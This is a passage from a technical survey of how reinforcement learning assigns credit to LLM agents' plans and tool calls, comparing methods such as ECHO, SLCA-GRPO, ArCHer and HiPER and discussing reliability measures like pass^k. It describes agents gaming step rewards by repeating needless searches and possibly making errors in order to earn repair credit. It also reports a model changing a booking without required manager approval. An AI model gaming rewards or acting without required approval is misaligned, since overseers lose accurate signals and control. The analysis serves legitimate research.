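When step scores are added up, an agent can also raise its total by taking unnecessary steps. In the scoring rules that Wei and colleagues gave their judge, a correctly formatted search with relevant results earns 0.4, minus 0.1 for every search so far, including the current one. A first such search therefore earns 0.3 and a second earns 0.2, so an agent that has already found the answer can still gain by searching again. Without the deduction, every repetition would earn the full 0.4, and when the team removed it, the agent's use of turns became excessive or erratic. Tripling the deduction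 reduced accuracy, presumably because some questions need several searches.

The same problem can occur with accurate scores. Suppose one trajectory solves a task in three steps, and another takes four safe steps before making a fatal mistake.

| Trajectory | Step scores | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and successful | 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Long and failed | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

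The sum favours the failed trajectory because it contains more safe-looking steps. PURE, a method for training models on mathematical reasoning, uses the lowest score instead. A step's return is the minimum of its own score and all later ones:

Gₜ = min(rₜ, rₜ₊₁, …, r_T)

When a run's score is the minimum of its step scores, extra safe steps can no longer make up for a bad one. This suits proofs, where one false step invalidates the conclusion, better than agents, which can often recover from mistakes. A shopping agent that opens the wrong product, goes back and buys the right one would still get the mistake's low score for the whole run. The minimum also gives a single unreliable score a lot of influence and penalises every good step before the fatal one.

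Oh and colleagues found no single best way to combine step scores when predicting whether an agent would succeed. The average score worked best for airline customer service, and the last step's score worked best for retail. They suggest this is because airline cases depend on a long negotiation, while a retail case often ends with one decisive tool call.

DM-PRM avoids the problem with sums by crediting each action only for its own score. This removes the reward for reaching a position where many more safe steps are possible, but each safe step can still get positive credit. Wei and colleagues tested a more extreme separation, in which PPO treated every turn as an independent task. The agents often earned high step rewards but gave wrong answers. With step rewards, average accuracy was 29.3%, compared with 44.7% when PPO trained on whole trajectories. Treating turns separately also hurt performance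 when only the outcome was rewarded, so the step scores weren't the sole cause.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that this holds if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount and Φ, the potential, is any fixed score for a state. The method is called potential-based shaping. It works because the rewards along a trajectory cancel out. With γ = 1, they add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential is always zero at the end, every trajectory from the same start gets the same total.

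Suppose a results page has a potential of 0.3 and a product page 0.5. Opening the product adds 0.2 to the agent's reward, and going back subtracts 0.2. An agent that opens the product and goes back ten times gains nothing, but it would gain 2 if it received a fixed 0.2 each time it opened a product.

Several of the methods above lack this guarantee. The search rewards used by Wei and colleagues don't cancel out when the agent repeats itself. Self-Credit reweights existing advantages instead of adding potential differences. Fan and colleagues say that DM-PRM's credit is not potential-based and can change the behaviour that training settles on.

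Information gain and AgentPRM's progress come closer to potential-based shaping, since both are differences between successive estimates. But the estimate just before the end is usually not zero. The gains in the probability of the correct answer add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so adding them to the outcome reward rewards the agent further for ending with high confidence in the correct answer. This changes the objective, though perhaps in a desirable way. Rescaling the gains at each step can also stop the intermediate estimates from cancelling, and if the model that supplies the potential keeps changing during training, the proof for a fixed Φ no longer applies.

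The guarantee also covers only the best possible behaviour, not what an agent learns in a limited number of attempts. A poor potential can still slow learning, and some scores can speed it up without the guarantee, as DM-PRM's did.

### An early plan error followed by productive steps

In trajectory B of the deposit task, the agent chooses simple interest, which is the wrong formula. A judge that did not detect this error would rate every later step as productive.

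Suppose such a judge scores all the steps in trajectories A to D. It gives 0.2 to reading the rate before loading the account and 0.8 to every other step, including both formulas. DM-PRM's original calculation turns these scores into credits of −3.00 and +0.33. Adding the credits to GRPO's advantages with a weight of 1 gives the following totals.

| Trajectory | Choice of formula | First tool call |
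|---|---|---|
| A (compound, load first) | +2.07 | +2.07 |
| B (simple, load first) | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| C (compound, read first) | −0.24 | −3.58 |
| D (simple, read first) | −0.24 | −3.58 |

The scores help with the order error. GRPO alone couldn't distinguish B's first call from D's, but with the scores, the right order has a clear advantage even after the wrong formula. The scores make no difference to the plan error because both formulas get the same extra 0.33. The preference for compound interest still comes entirely from A's success.

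The scores can even make the plan error worse. If all four attempts choose simple interest, they all fail and GRPO's advantages are zero. But if two of them also read the rate too early, the judge's scores again give every choice of formula +0.33, so training makes simple interest more likely. Comparing formulas only with other formulas would prevent this by reducing the credit to zero, but it wouldn't teach the agent the right formula.

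A model that predicts success, such as AgentPRM, could in principle do better. If it had learned that simple interest always fails on this task, it would attribute B's whole loss to the choice of formula, as the value function did. But to learn this, it needs enough attempts with each formula, and it has to recognise which formula a new task requires.

With information gain, the error would probably show up too late. Before the agent reads the rate, the probability of the exact answer, 11,576.25, is tiny whichever formula it has chosen. When the agent reads the 5% rate, the probability jumps in trajectory A but not in B, so B misses the reward at this step even though the agent read the rate correctly.

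There is little direct evidence on how well real scorers handle this. DM-PRM's judge has some advantage because it is told that an attempt failed and can look for the reason. On WebShop, it is instructed to identify the step that went wrong. But this information may not be enough, since the judge that Barke and colleagues tested almost never recognised the few wrong plans in its sample when it had only a checklist.

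In airline tasks, the average progress advantage scores of successful and failed attempts differed from the beginning, but in retail tasks they stayed close until near the end. The early gap in airline tasks could reflect bad plans or harder requests. Oh and colleagues could test this by giving the same agent the same request with a right plan and a wrong plan, then checking whether the scores diverge at the plan or only once its consequences appear.

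## Training that separates an error's source from its effects

A judge that scores each step may penalize the step where an error becomes visible, such as the calculator call in trajectory B, instead of the step where it began. Some training methods therefore try to identify the decision that caused an error. Others divide the agent's output into parts, such as subgoals and actions, and assign credit to each part separately.

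### One wrong item, four kinds of responsibility

ECHO, the method for which Diao and colleagues adopted equal shares of responsibility, appeared in October 2026. Their main example is a shopping agent whose user wants item A and will pay only by gift card.

| Step | What the agent does | Type of event | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects item B, which has the identifier K72 | New error | −0.13 |
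| 2 | Checks the stock of K72 | Inherited error | 0 |
| 3 | Keeps using K72 after the mismatch has become visible | Missed correction | −0.13 |
| 4 | Switches to item A | Successful correction | +0.07 |
| 5 | Pays by credit card | New error | −0.24 |

The credits are approximate and follow from ECHO's formulas, explained below. They supplement the usual GRPO advantage, which still depends on the outcome.

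A new error breaks a task requirement that the agent had the information to respect. An inherited error results from an earlier mistake that the agent cannot yet see. In a missed correction, the agent can see a mistake and could act on it but leaves it in place. A successful correction restores the requirement, and a tool result or a record of the environment's state must confirm this.

Steps 2 and 3 both act on the wrong item, but the agent could have known this only at step 3. Penalising every step involving K72 would discourage stock checks, which are sensible.

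Diao and colleagues found all four types in Qwen3 models before training. Asked to order a five-pound bag of rice, one model entered a quantity of five, which is a new error. Another tried to switch on a car's cruise control, read that the engine had to be running, and sent the same command again, which is a missed correction. A third searched its memory for a fact about the user's career that it had deleted in an earlier session. Nothing in its current context mentioned the deletion, so the failed search was an inherited error.

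### Judging a decision without hindsight

The whole trajectory shows that K72 was the wrong item, so a judge that reads it may attribute the error to step 2 for using K72. Diao and colleagues call this hindsight leakage. It could affect DM-PRM, whose judge receives the full log and the outcome when it scores each step.

ECHO uses the same judge model in two separate roles.

1. The judge reads the full trajectory and proposes possible errors, the links between them, and any repairs.
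2. The program selects up to eight actions for review. Up to six come from the judge's proposals, and at least two come from the rest of the trajectory, in case the judge missed something.
3. For each selected action, the judge receives only what the agent could see at that moment, the action itself and the descriptions of the available tools. It does not receive its own earlier proposals.
4. The program combines the two readings. The second decides whether the agent acted badly, and the first shows what the action led to.

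This resembles Chockler and Halpern's distinction between responsibility and blame, since the second reading depends on what the agent knew. Later events can still affect which actions the judge reviews and the size of a penalty, but not whether a decision was a mistake given what the agent knew.

The judge can also abstain, in which case the action gets only the outcome-based advantage. Human annotators check a sample of verdicts from each of six categories, and ECHO uses a category only if the sample shows with enough confidence that at most 10% of its verdicts are wrong. With the minimum sample of 50, a single wrong verdict is enough to exclude the category.

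### Counting a consequence once

Steps 1 and 3 both contributed to the agent's use of the wrong item. If each received the full penalty, the same consequence would count twice, and an agent that failed to notice its mistake five times would receive six full penalties for one wrong item. ECHO divides the consequence equally among the responsible decisions. The weight of an error is

weight = κ + (1 − κ) × M / n

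where n is the number of decisions that share the consequence and M is its size. The constant κ, set to 0.25, is a fixed charge for making a bad decision at all. M is the requirement's share of the task multiplied by a severity of ½ for reversible damage or 1 for permanent damage.

The shopping task has two requirements, so each counts for half. The wrong item was reversible, which gives M = 0.25, and two decisions share it. Steps 1 and 3 therefore each weigh 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.125, or about 0.34. If the credit card payment is final, M is 0.5 and step 5 weighs 0.625. The three weights add up to more than 1, so ECHO scales them down to a total of 1 and then halves them, which gives the penalties in the table. (This treats the missed correction as a bad decision in its own right and leaves out an adjustment for how far an error spreads.)

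### Credit for repairing one's own mistake

Step 4 deserves some credit, because an agent should learn to repair its mistakes. The same kind of calculation would give the repair about 0.22. But that is more than the 0.13 the agent lost by choosing the wrong item, so an agent rewarded this way might learn to make mistakes in order to repair them.

ECHO therefore limits the credit for a repair to half the penalty for the original error, which is about 0.07 here. If several steps repair the same error, they share this amount. The limit doesn't apply when something outside the agent's control, such as a tool outage, caused the problem.

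The cap prevents repairs of the agent's own errors from producing a net gain within a trajectory, provided the judge has identified the errors correctly. Training may still fail to reduce errors, because the same network produces both the errors and the repairs. Diao and colleagues construct a case in which strengthening the repair also makes the original error more likely. If the repair's probability responds to the shared change more than four times as strongly as the error's, training increases the number of errors despite the cap.

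### How well ECHO works

The most informative comparison kept the outcome reward and varied only the penalties for individual steps. The agent was Qwen3-8B, tested on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the simulated customer can also take actions. ECHO scored 9.51 points higher than training on outcomes alone and 2.77 points higher than the best of three simple rules, which penalised only the first error. The other two penalised every error or one chosen at random.

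So penalising the first error alone produced most of the improvement. ECHO also didn't perform best on all τ²-Bench tasks. Penalising every error worked better on airline tasks, and penalising the first error worked better on telecom tasks.

On the multi-turn part of BFCL-v3, a test of function calling, ECHO scored 8.76 points higher than training on outcomes alone and 4.42 points higher than the best simple rule, which this time was to penalise every error. On the tasks where a necessary function was missing, all three simple rules did worse than training on outcomes alone. Penalising the wrong steps can therefore harm training.

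The table compares the ECHO agent with other trained models of the same size.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before training | Best competing model | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3, multi-turn | 28.88 | 43.70 | 49.17 |
| BFCL-v4 | 41.58 | 55.72 | 56.91 |
| τ-bench | 36.65 | 49.10 | 50.59 |
| τ²-Bench | 26.44 | 40.16 | 40.56 |
| ToolSandbox | 59.74 | 68.85 | 74.42 |
| ACEBench-Agent | 60.00 | 60.70 | 60.08 |

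ECHO led on five of the six tests with both the 8-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter models. On ACEBench-Agent, it trailed the best competitor by 0.62 points at 8B and 0.87 at 4B, and training hardly changed the larger model's score. On the airline part of τ²-Bench, it scored 42.10, well below the 49.00 of a competitor called Simia-RL. The competing models learned from different data by different methods, so this table is weaker evidence about credit assignment than the comparison of penalties. The scores also have no error bars, and a lead of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

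The gain on ToolSandbox is encouraging because ECHO trained only on 92 retail and airline tasks from τ²-Bench.

Diao and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Performance on both τ²-Bench and BFCL-v3 fell most when they removed the separate reading without hindsight, and least when they removed the cap on repair credit. It fell by an intermediate amount when they stopped sharing consequences or stopped excluding unreliable verdicts. The small effect of the cap suggests that agents rarely exploited repair credit in these experiments, though longer training might give them more opportunity to learn how.

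The choice of judge also affected the results, but a judge's tool-use skill was a poor predictor of how well the trained agent performed. Kimi-K2.6 Thinking produced the best agent, 1.24 points ahead of the one trained with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, even though that Qwen model scored higher on the tool-use benchmark BFCL-v4. Nemotron-3-Super-120B had the lowest BFCL-v4 score of the five judges but produced a better agent than the two smaller Qwen judges.

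The judge adds considerable computation. The training run covered 7,200 trajectories, each with up to nine requests to the judge, or at most 64,800 requests, not counting retries.

### Separate credit for calls and answers

ECHO needs a capable judge to trace each error. Dividing every trajectory at a fixed point takes less compute. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) divides each trajectory into the tool segment, which contains all the reasoning and tool calls, and the final answer to the user.

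Two customer enquiries show the problem. In the first, a customer asks where order 4421 is. The agent should look up the order's status but requests its whole history. The history happens to include the current status, so the agent correctly answers that the parcel will arrive by 5 p.m. In the second, a customer asks whether order A1842 can be refunded to the original payment method. The agent correctly looks up the order and the refund policy, which allows only store credit for opened electronics. It then wrongly answers yes, because the order is within the 30-day return period.

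Suppose we score the tool use and the answer separately, and compare each score with the average for the other attempts at the same enquiry. The scores here are invented, but the signs of the differences match the two cases.

| Enquiry | Tool score minus average | Answer score minus average | Sum | GRPO's effect on the calls | SLCA-GRPO's effect on the calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 | Encourages | Discourages |
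| Refund | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | Discourages | Encourages |

GRPO adds the two scores and gives every token an advantage based on the sum, so it rewards the unsuitable call in the first case and penalises the correct calls in the second. SLCA-GRPO uses GRPO's formula to calculate a separate advantage from each score, then applies the tool advantage only to tokens in the tool segment and the answer advantage only to tokens in the answer. The method needs a separate score for the tool calls but no extra attempts. Zhan and colleagues compare the calls with a reference list, checking the format, the names of the tools, their arguments and the number of calls in the first round. An LLM judge scores the answer.

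The reference list can be too strict. Requesting the order history gave the customer the right answer, but it counts as a bad call mainly because the reference uses another tool. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their score may penalise valid alternatives. When they replaced it with a judge that decided only whether the agent had solved the task, SLCA-GRPO still beat GRPO by 1.33 to 4.64 points, depending on the test.

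### Where SLCA-GRPO's gains come from

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B. The agent trained on the Toucan dataset, with some tasks held back for testing. The figures are success rates or accuracies averaged over three runs. The table includes two earlier methods, ToolPO and RLTR, which Zhan and colleagues implemented themselves.

| Method | Toucan | BFCL-v3, single-turn | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
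| Imitating example trajectories | 72.14% | 67.89% | 32.54% |
| GRPO | 76.60% | 68.41% | 31.87% |
| RLTR | 65.45% | 63.11% | 33.72% |
| ToolPO, success decided by an LLM judge | 20.00% | 24.59% | 30.44% |
| ToolPO, success decided by a rule | 77.35% | 68.86% | 34.18% |
| SLCA-GRPO | 79.13% | 69.77% | 41.02% |

SLCA-GRPO outscored GRPO by 2.53, 1.36 and 9.15 percentage points when both had the same starting model, data, rewards and number of attempts. Of the three results, the Toucan one is the least independent of the training objective, because an attempt counts as successful if its tool score is at least 0.9, and SLCA-GRPO trains the calls to raise that score. On τ²-Bench, success rose on retail and telecom tasks but fell from 33.75% to 28.27% on airline tasks.

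Giving the two segments separate credit explains only part of the improvement. SLCA-GRPO also rescales each score separately, whereas GRPO rescales their sum. Zhan and colleagues tested the two changes with the following variants.

| Scores that train the calls | Scores that train the answer | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tool score | Answer score | 41.02% |
| Tool score | Both | 41.36% |
| Both | Answer score | 33.95% |
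| Both | Both | 37.42% |
| Sum of the scores, rescaled together (GRPO) | The same sum | 31.87% |

Rescaling the two scores separately, while still training every token on both, raised success from 31.87% to 37.42%, more than half of the total gain. Training the calls on the tool score alone added a further 5.51 points on average across the two pairs of variants that differ only in this. Training the answer on both scores, rather than on the answer score alone, made almost no difference when the calls were trained on the tool score alone, but it added about 3.5 points when the calls were trained on both.

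ToolPO gives the final answer an advantage based on overall success. Tool calls get that same advantage plus a second one for their own quality, so a call can still get credit for a good answer. When an LLM judge decided whether the attempt succeeded, the 7B model collapsed and opened far more tool calls than it closed. When a rule based on the reference calls replaced the judge, ToolPO did slightly better than GRPO on all three tests. The collapse depended on the outcome reward, so it doesn't show that adding the two advantages is a mistake. With Qwen3-8B, even the version with the LLM judge came within 0.4 points of SLCA-GRPO on τ²-Bench.

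RLTR uses one model, called the planner, to make tool calls and a separate model to write the answer. Only the planner learns during RLTR's training. Its reward depends on whether an LLM judge thinks it gathered everything necessary, with deductions for repeated calls and errors. The planner both plans and makes the calls, so RLTR doesn't separate a bad plan from a bad call either.

SLCA-GRPO has the same limitation because it gives every token in the tool segment the same advantage, so it doesn't separate planning from calls or one call from another. In trajectory B of the deposit task, the tool score would fall because the calculator received the wrong formula, and the correct calls that loaded the account and read the rate would share the penalty. In trajectory C, the score would fall only because the wrong rate reached the calculator. The score doesn't depend on the order of calls from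 one round to the next, so the order error itself wouldn't lower it.

### Turns and tokens

Hierarchical methods divide the agent's decisions by level. Zhang regards *ArCHer* as the pioneering example for LLM agents. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) designed it to avoid estimating a value for every token across a long conversation. One earlier method that estimated these values took more than ten days to train on one of their tasks, while imitating the successful attempts took less than a day.

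ArCHer's upper level learns the value of whole turns and the lower level learns to write them. At the upper level, the estimates follow

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γV(s′)

where a is everything the model writes in one turn, r is any immediate reward, and s′ is the conversation after the reply or tool result. At the lower level, the method treats the turn's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), as its reward and trains the model to write turns with a higher one. In the basic version, every token in the turn gets the same credit.

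The upper level can learn from old conversations as well as new ones, so it needs fewer interactions with users or websites. Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as many samples as methods such as PPO, which learn only from new attempts.

ArCHer can assign a failure to a turn, but its two levels don't correspond to plans and tool calls. If the agent chooses simple interest in one turn and loads the account in the next, ArCHer would assign the failure to the first turn, provided its value estimates are accurate. But if the agent does both in one turn, the choice of formula and the tool call get the same credit.

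Zhang describes two later methods that account for planning explicitly. HICRA distinguishes planning tokens from procedural ones in written reasoning. PilotRL trains first on whole plans, then on steps within a plan, and finally on tokens.

### Subgoals and actions

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent state its plan as it goes. In every turn, a single model writes whether it will keep or switch its subgoal, what the subgoal is, and which action it will take next. No one tells it which subgoals to choose. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, for example, its subgoals might be to find a cup, then clean it, and then put it away.

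HiPER learns two value functions. V_high(s) is the expected reward when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal in situation s. V_low(s, o) is the expected reward when it is already pursuing subgoal o. In their simplest form, without discounting, the three advantages are:

action: A = (rewards until the subgoal ends) + V_high(s at the next choice of subgoal) − V_low(s, o)

subgoal: A = (all rewards from this point on) − V_high(s)

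switch: A = (q − β) × [V_high(s) − V_low(s, old subgoal)]

If the subgoal lasts until the end of the attempt, the V_high term for the action is zero. In the last formula, q is 1 if the agent switches subgoals and 0 if it keeps the old one, and β is the agent's probability of switching. Suppose the chance of success is 0.4 with the old subgoal and 0.6 with a new one, and β is 0.25. Switching then gets 0.75 × 0.2 = +0.15, and keeping the old subgoal gets −0.25 × 0.2 = −0.05.

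In the deposit task, the formula could be a subgoal that the agent keeps until it answers. With perfect value functions, HiPER would assign the following credit.

| Trajectory | Subgoal: choice of formula | Action: loading or reading first |
|---|---|---|
| A (compound, load first) | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| B (simple, load first) | −0.25 | 0 |
| C (compound, read first) | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| D (simple, read first) | −0.25 | 0 |

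B's correct call no longer gets a penalty for the wrong formula. A correct formula is less protected from a wrong call, because C's correct formula gets the same −0.25 as the wrong one in B. Only their averages over attempts differ, at +0.25 for the compound formula and −0.25 for simple interest, as with an ordinary value function. HiPER can therefore teach the agent which plan is better, but a developer can't tell from the credit for one failed attempt whether its plan was bad.

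### How much the hierarchy contributes

With Qwen2.5-7B, HiPER completed 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.8% and 75.2% for GiGPO. Peng and colleagues took the GiGPO figures from its original paper. HiPER also learned faster, passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO took about 140.

Some of this comes from asking the agent to state subgoals, whichever method assigns credit. Peng and colleagues tested this by giving the other methods the same prompt. The table shows average success on ALFWorld over three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

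| Method | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

PPO is the closest comparison because HiPER builds on it. The prompt alone raised PPO's success by 13.1 points, and HiPER's separate advantages added another 14.0. The prompt didn't help GRPO, which still gave every token the same credit. When GiGPO used the same prompt, HiPER led it by 4.2 points, but GiGPO did slightly better on tasks that involve two objects (92.9% against 91.3%). With the same small model on WebShop, HiPER scored 71.4% with a standard deviation of 9.0, so its 4-point lead over GiGPO there is uncertain.

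Peng and colleagues prove that HiPER assigns credit to actions with less noise than an ordinary value function does, if the subgoals carry useful information about future rewards. The proof assumes perfect value functions, which no agent has.

The subgoals also have to affect what the agent does. An agent could write "use compound interest" and then calculate simple interest, and HiPER has no separate check that an action follows from its subgoal. With accurate values, the calculation would get negative credit, but the correct subgoal would also lose credit whenever the agent ignored it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that agents that run every kind of plan through the same generic loop have particular difficulty preserving hierarchical plans. HiPER's training may reduce this problem because the agent learns to write subgoals and actions together, but its success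 rates don't show whether the actions match the subgoals.

### Telling a wrong plan from a wrong call

The four methods would treat the two errors in the deposit task differently.

| Method | Parts with separate credit | Wrong formula in B | Early reading of the rate in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | Individual actions | Penalty for the choice, if the judge notices it | Penalty for the call, if the agent could have known better |
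| SLCA-GRPO | Tool segment and final answer | Penalty for the whole tool segment | Penalty for the whole tool segment |
| ArCHer | Turns | Penalty for the turn with the formula | Penalty for the turn with the call |
| HiPER | Switches, subgoals and actions | Penalty for the subgoal | Penalty for the action, and in this attempt for the subgoal too |

ECHO comes closest to identifying the source of an error in a single attempt. The deposit task asks for yearly compounding, so using simple interest breaks a requirement the agent can see, and the judge should label it a new error. ECHO could then discourage simple interest even if every attempt used it and failed, a case where GRPO would provide no training signal. ECHO could also penalise both errors in trajectory D, even though correcting only one would not have helped.

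This depends on the judge recognising the wrong formula. The judge tested by Barke and colleagues rarely recognised wrong plans until it received a list of broken rules, and ECHO's list of task requirements may help similarly. But ECHO may not penalise a bad plan that breaks no stated requirement, such as searching for a figure where it is unlikely to be.

ECHO's event types describe how a decision relates to an error, and both a wrong formula and a wrong customer number count as new errors. ECHO can therefore penalize the right decision, but a developer can't tell from the event type whether the agent planned badly or made a bad tool call. HiPER distinguishes the two, but only if the agent states its plan as a subgoal and training includes enough attempts to learn accurate values.

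Diao and colleagues had people verify 100 examples of responsibility, which tests whether a judge can tell a new error from an inherited one. Neither they nor Peng and colleagues measured how often the penalty for a bad plan fell on the plan. Researchers could measure this by inserting a wrong subgoal into some successful attempts and a wrong tool call into others, letting the agent continue, and checking which part of the trajectory loses credit.

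## Reliability over repeated runs and in use

How much an agent gains from making fewer plan errors or fewer tool-call errors depends on how long its tasks are and how often it has to repeat them.

### Plan errors and step errors over many steps

Suppose an agent chooses a wrong plan 20% of the time and then has to take 50 steps, each of which goes right 99% of the time. A wrong plan or a single wrong step ruins the attempt. If all these errors are independent, the chance of success is

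0.8 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.8 × 0.605 ≈ 48%

Removing every plan error raises the success rate to about 61%, and halving the step error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises it to about 62%. The two repairs help about equally because the agent has 50 chances to make a step error and only one to choose the wrong plan. With other task lengths, one repair is clearly better.

| Steps | No repair | No plan errors | Half the step error rate |
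|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 90% | 76% |
| 50 | 48% | 61% | 62% |
| 200 | 11% | 13% | 29% |

Real agents don't fit these assumptions well. They recover from some mistakes, and an agent that repairs half of its step errors does as well as one that makes half as many. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also distinguishes attempts that succeed despite a mistake and attempts that fail without a single decisive mistake, two outcomes that the calculation leaves out.

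Errors also tend to cluster, as in the addition task, where wrong answers in the context led to more wrong answers. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) found a similar pattern in Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks with real software. When an agent called a tool that most successful attempts at the task had not used, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to use another such tool.

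An agent with a 1% error rate per step makes an average of half an error over 50 steps. If the errors are independent, 61% of attempts have none, but if they come in bursts of five, about 90% have none. Multiplying average step accuracies can therefore make an agent look less reliable than it is, although a burst may be harder to recover from than a single error.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

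An agent that processes refunds has to get the same kind of task right again and again. The creators of τ-bench introduced a measure for this in 2024, called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. The older measure pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. If the agent succeeds with probability p each time, independently, then

pass^k = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

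Suppose the agent with 50-step tasks always chooses the wrong plan on the same 20% of tasks and never on the others, while its step errors occur by chance. The table shows the results over five attempts at each task.

| | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 48% | 79% | 6% |
| No plan errors | 61% | 99% | 8% |
| Half the step error rate | 62% | 80% | 23% |

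The two repairs still have nearly the same effect on average success. But repairing the plans lets the agent do tasks it could never do before, while reducing step errors makes it more reliable on tasks it could already do. If the agent instead had a 20% chance of choosing a wrong plan in every attempt at every task, the two repairs would also give it similar chances of succeeding on all five attempts (8% and 9%).

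*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an agent running on GPT-5 that attempted each OSWorld task ten times. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and in all ten attempts on about 36%.

Newer models show gaps too. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) introduced ThinkingBox, Microsoft's system for testing agents on business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or extending an insurance payment. They had each of 18 models attempt each of 507 tasks 20 times. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows the share of each model's failed attempts that were on tasks it never passed.

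| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times | Failures on tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 | 22% |

GPT-6 Astra had a lower average than GPT-5.4, but there were far more tasks that it passed on every run. Claude Opus 5.5, which Microsoft tested later, averaged 67.2% and passed 241 tasks on every run, the same number as Opus 5.

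The paper reports a pass^20 of 30.6% for GPT-5.4, although the model passed only 128 tasks (25.2%) in every run. The score is higher because the paper estimates each task's pass^20 as the observed success rate to the power of 20, so a task passed 19 times out of 20 still contributes 0.36. Pass^20 scores from different papers are comparable only if they are estimated the same way.

### Repetition as evidence about the cause

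Repeating a failed task helps diagnose the failure, because a systematic error returns in every attempt and a chance error usually doesn't. In the 50-step example with systematic plan errors, the probability that the plan was wrong is 39% after one failure, 80% after three failures in a row on the same task, and 96% after five.

By this reasoning, most of GPT-6 Astra's failures in ThinkingBox had a systematic cause and most of Kimi-K3's did not. The inference is approximate, because a model with a 5% chance of passing a task on each attempt would fail all 20 36% of the time.

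A failure that recurs in every run can have a cause other than a bad plan. In the welding study, GPT-4.1 made the same order error in all three attempts at one question. Misleading documentation or a faulty grader would also produce the same failure every time. Conversely, an agent may choose a bad plan only occasionally.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests whether a failure comes from the agent's general behaviour or from one particular task. It builds "sibling" tasks in which the same error could occur but the incidental details differ, and runs the same agent on them. It attributes the error to the agent's behaviour if the error recurs in a large enough share of the siblings, and to the original task if it never recurs. ProbeAgent counts an error at most once per sibling, so a single odd task can't decide the result.

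*Memphis* (2026), a small case study, found that an agent made the same mistakes in all three rounds. It stopped looking for lights in one version of a simulated task and improvised unsuitable stands in another. The improvised stands also accounted for 14 of 16 failures in an earlier simulator with different code, so the fault probably lay with the agent, even if the situation affected which mistake it made.

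Lee compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. Of 2,286 combinations of model and task, each run three times, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% had mixed results. In the mixed group, successful attempts used tools slightly closer to the usual set for the task. This difference became statistically clear only three quarters of the way through the attempts. Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually instead of making one pivotal mistake.

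This doesn't rule out early plan errors. The measure records which tools an agent used, but not their order or arguments, and all four trajectories in the deposit task use the same tools. An agent may also turn to unusual tools because its attempt is already failing. The comparison also leaves out tasks that a model failed every time, which is where a systematic plan error would be.

To test the role of plans, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave three smaller models one plan to reuse in every attempt and turned off random sampling. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts changed from 22.2% to 21.9% for one model, from 12.5% to 18.8% for the second and from 15.2% to 16.9% for the third. Turning off random sampling alone gave 16.6%, 18.0% and 20.5%, respectively. The fixed plan therefore added little on average, perhaps because reusing a bad plan repeats its errors in every attempt.

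Clearer instructions helped more, though the team tested them on other models. Success in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. So some of the inconsistency came from ambiguous instructions. However, the team wrote the clarifications using the grading scripts, which a user would not have. Two rounds of refining a plan then raised GPT-5's result to 65.1% but left Claude's slightly lower, at 66.2%.

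### Training for consistency

Training on outcomes alone can make an agent much more consistent. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* uses GRPO to train Qwen3.8-27B on 187 tasks from outside the benchmark, with the ThinkingBox verdict as the reward.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed all 20 times | 38 | 107 |
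| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

One task asked the agent to move a traveller from a suite to a cheaper room, which required a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, it never changed the booking, and it passed the task in 19 attempts.

The model became better at repeating its successes but didn't solve more tasks overall. The choice of training tasks may partly explain this. To avoid groups with equal rewards, Microsoft kept only tasks that the untrained model seemed to solve between 8% and 90% of the time. Training on such tasks can make occasional successes more regular, but it helps little when the plan is wrong every time.

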